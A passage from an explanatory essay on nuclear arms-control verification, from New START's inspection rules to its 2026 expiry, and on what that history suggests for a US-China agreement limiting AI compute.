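These are serious objections, but the group overstated others. It claimed that all of Russia could now be a missile base. The treaty did drop START's limits on the size of bases and deployment areas, but Woolf explains that deployed mobile missiles still had to be based at declared ICBM bases and spares had to stay at listed sites. The group also complained that hosts would have 24 hours instead of nine to prepare for inspectors, but START had already allowed 24 hours for recalling road-mobile launchers.

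Ford, who had criticized the missing limit on spares, also noted that New START might not cover missiles carried on trains. The treaty defined a mobile launcher as including a "self-propelled" device, but a locomotive pulls a railcar. Supporters replied that the treaty's general definition of an ICBM launcher covered railcars too, and that a joint commission could work out the inspection rules if missile trains returned. Russia had closed its last missile train base in 2007.

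The Obama administration replied mainly that Russia had little to gain from cheating, because the United States could respond to secretly added missiles by putting more warheads on its own missiles and bombers. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, told the Senate that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under the treaty. Officials also pointed out that rejecting New START would not bring back the old inspections, which had ended with START.

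The numbers mostly support the administration. If Russia had built eight missiles a year and hidden half of them, after ten years it would have had 40 hidden missiles and 40 fewer declared ones. In September 2012 it declared 491 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700, so it could have deployed those 40 openly. But it was much closer to the warhead limit, with 1,499 out of 1,550, so hidden missiles with several warheads each would have been more useful to Russia than the missile count alone suggests.

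The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, and each side used all 18 of its annual inspections in the first two years. But the looser rules depended on low production and tolerable relations between the two governments, neither of which a treaty can guarantee.

### From suspension to expiry

In early 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, which the two governments had earlier extended for five years. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks include France and the United Kingdom, neither of which concerned how well missiles could be counted under the treaty. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and flight-test measurements, and the United States responded by doing the same, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

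New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits informally for another year, and President Trump had called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally answered, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Six days after the treaty expired, Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, promised that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Trump instead wanted a new treaty, which his officials wanted to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage" and argued that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first.

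Little has changed since. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source who said that the two governments were not talking and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but it mentions no new limits or inspections.

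Outsiders still know a good deal about Russia's missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) used commercial satellite images and other open sources to conclude that Russia's ICBM upgrades were well behind schedule. It estimated that Russia had about 4,400 warheads for its nuclear forces in March. Analysts can base such estimates on many years of treaty data. If an agreement on compute collapsed early, analysts tracking compute would have much less data to start from.

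### Washington, Beijing and compute

The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable arsenals when they negotiated START. The United States and China have very unequal access to advanced AI chips, so almost any simple limit would favor one of them. Suppose the United States had 10 million chips and China had 2 million. A cap of 5 million each would require the United States to give up half its chips and let China more than double its own. Freezing both totals would preserve the American lead, which China would have little reason to accept.

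START's negotiators could offset a concession on one kind of weapon with a gain on another. In a compute agreement, the United States might similarly relax its export controls in return for monitors at Chinese chip factories. But if China later expelled the monitors, the United States could not take back the chips it had sold.

Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which both governments declare large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. He thinks this is plausible only if neither expects a short lead in AI to become permanent. A government that expects the leader to win everything has no reason to warn its rival. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, and Daley sees no comparable basis for restraint in a winner-take-all AI race.

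Private ownership makes the bargain both easier and harder. Foreign inspectors have visited private factories before, such as the rocket plant in Magna, Utah, but those factories made weapons for the government. AI companies have many other customers and must protect commercial secrets, and each government would have to pass laws requiring the companies to cooperate. But Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites to be easier to inspect because they contain fewer military secrets.

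That advantage shrinks if the armed forces use the same chips. Daley points out that one cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. A government could move its military work into separate buildings and open the rest to inspectors, but a rival would then know which buildings to attack first. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the broader dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

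The two countries also differ in how much outsiders can learn without an agreement. Outsiders can learn about American companies from building permits, financial filings and press reports, while China controls its press. During the Cold War, American openness led Washington to ask for inspections and Moscow to resist them. The same could easily happen with compute. CSIS expects China to avoid nuclear arms control until its forces are closer to American ones in number and quality. If Beijing took the same view of chips, it would wait to negotiate until its own factories caught up.

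Even willing governments would have to persuade skeptics at home. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept rather than technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections. Daley fears that opponents of a compute agreement would treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification had failed. Negotiators would then ask for more intrusive checks, which would increase the other side's fear of spying.

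States have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. Domestic change can also create an opening for an agreement, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). The Soviet change of mind before the INF Treaty fits that pattern. Such openings may not last long enough to develop verification technology from scratch. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later used in the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. Daley wants similar joint work on AI to begin before governments settle their positions, but on a much shorter schedule.
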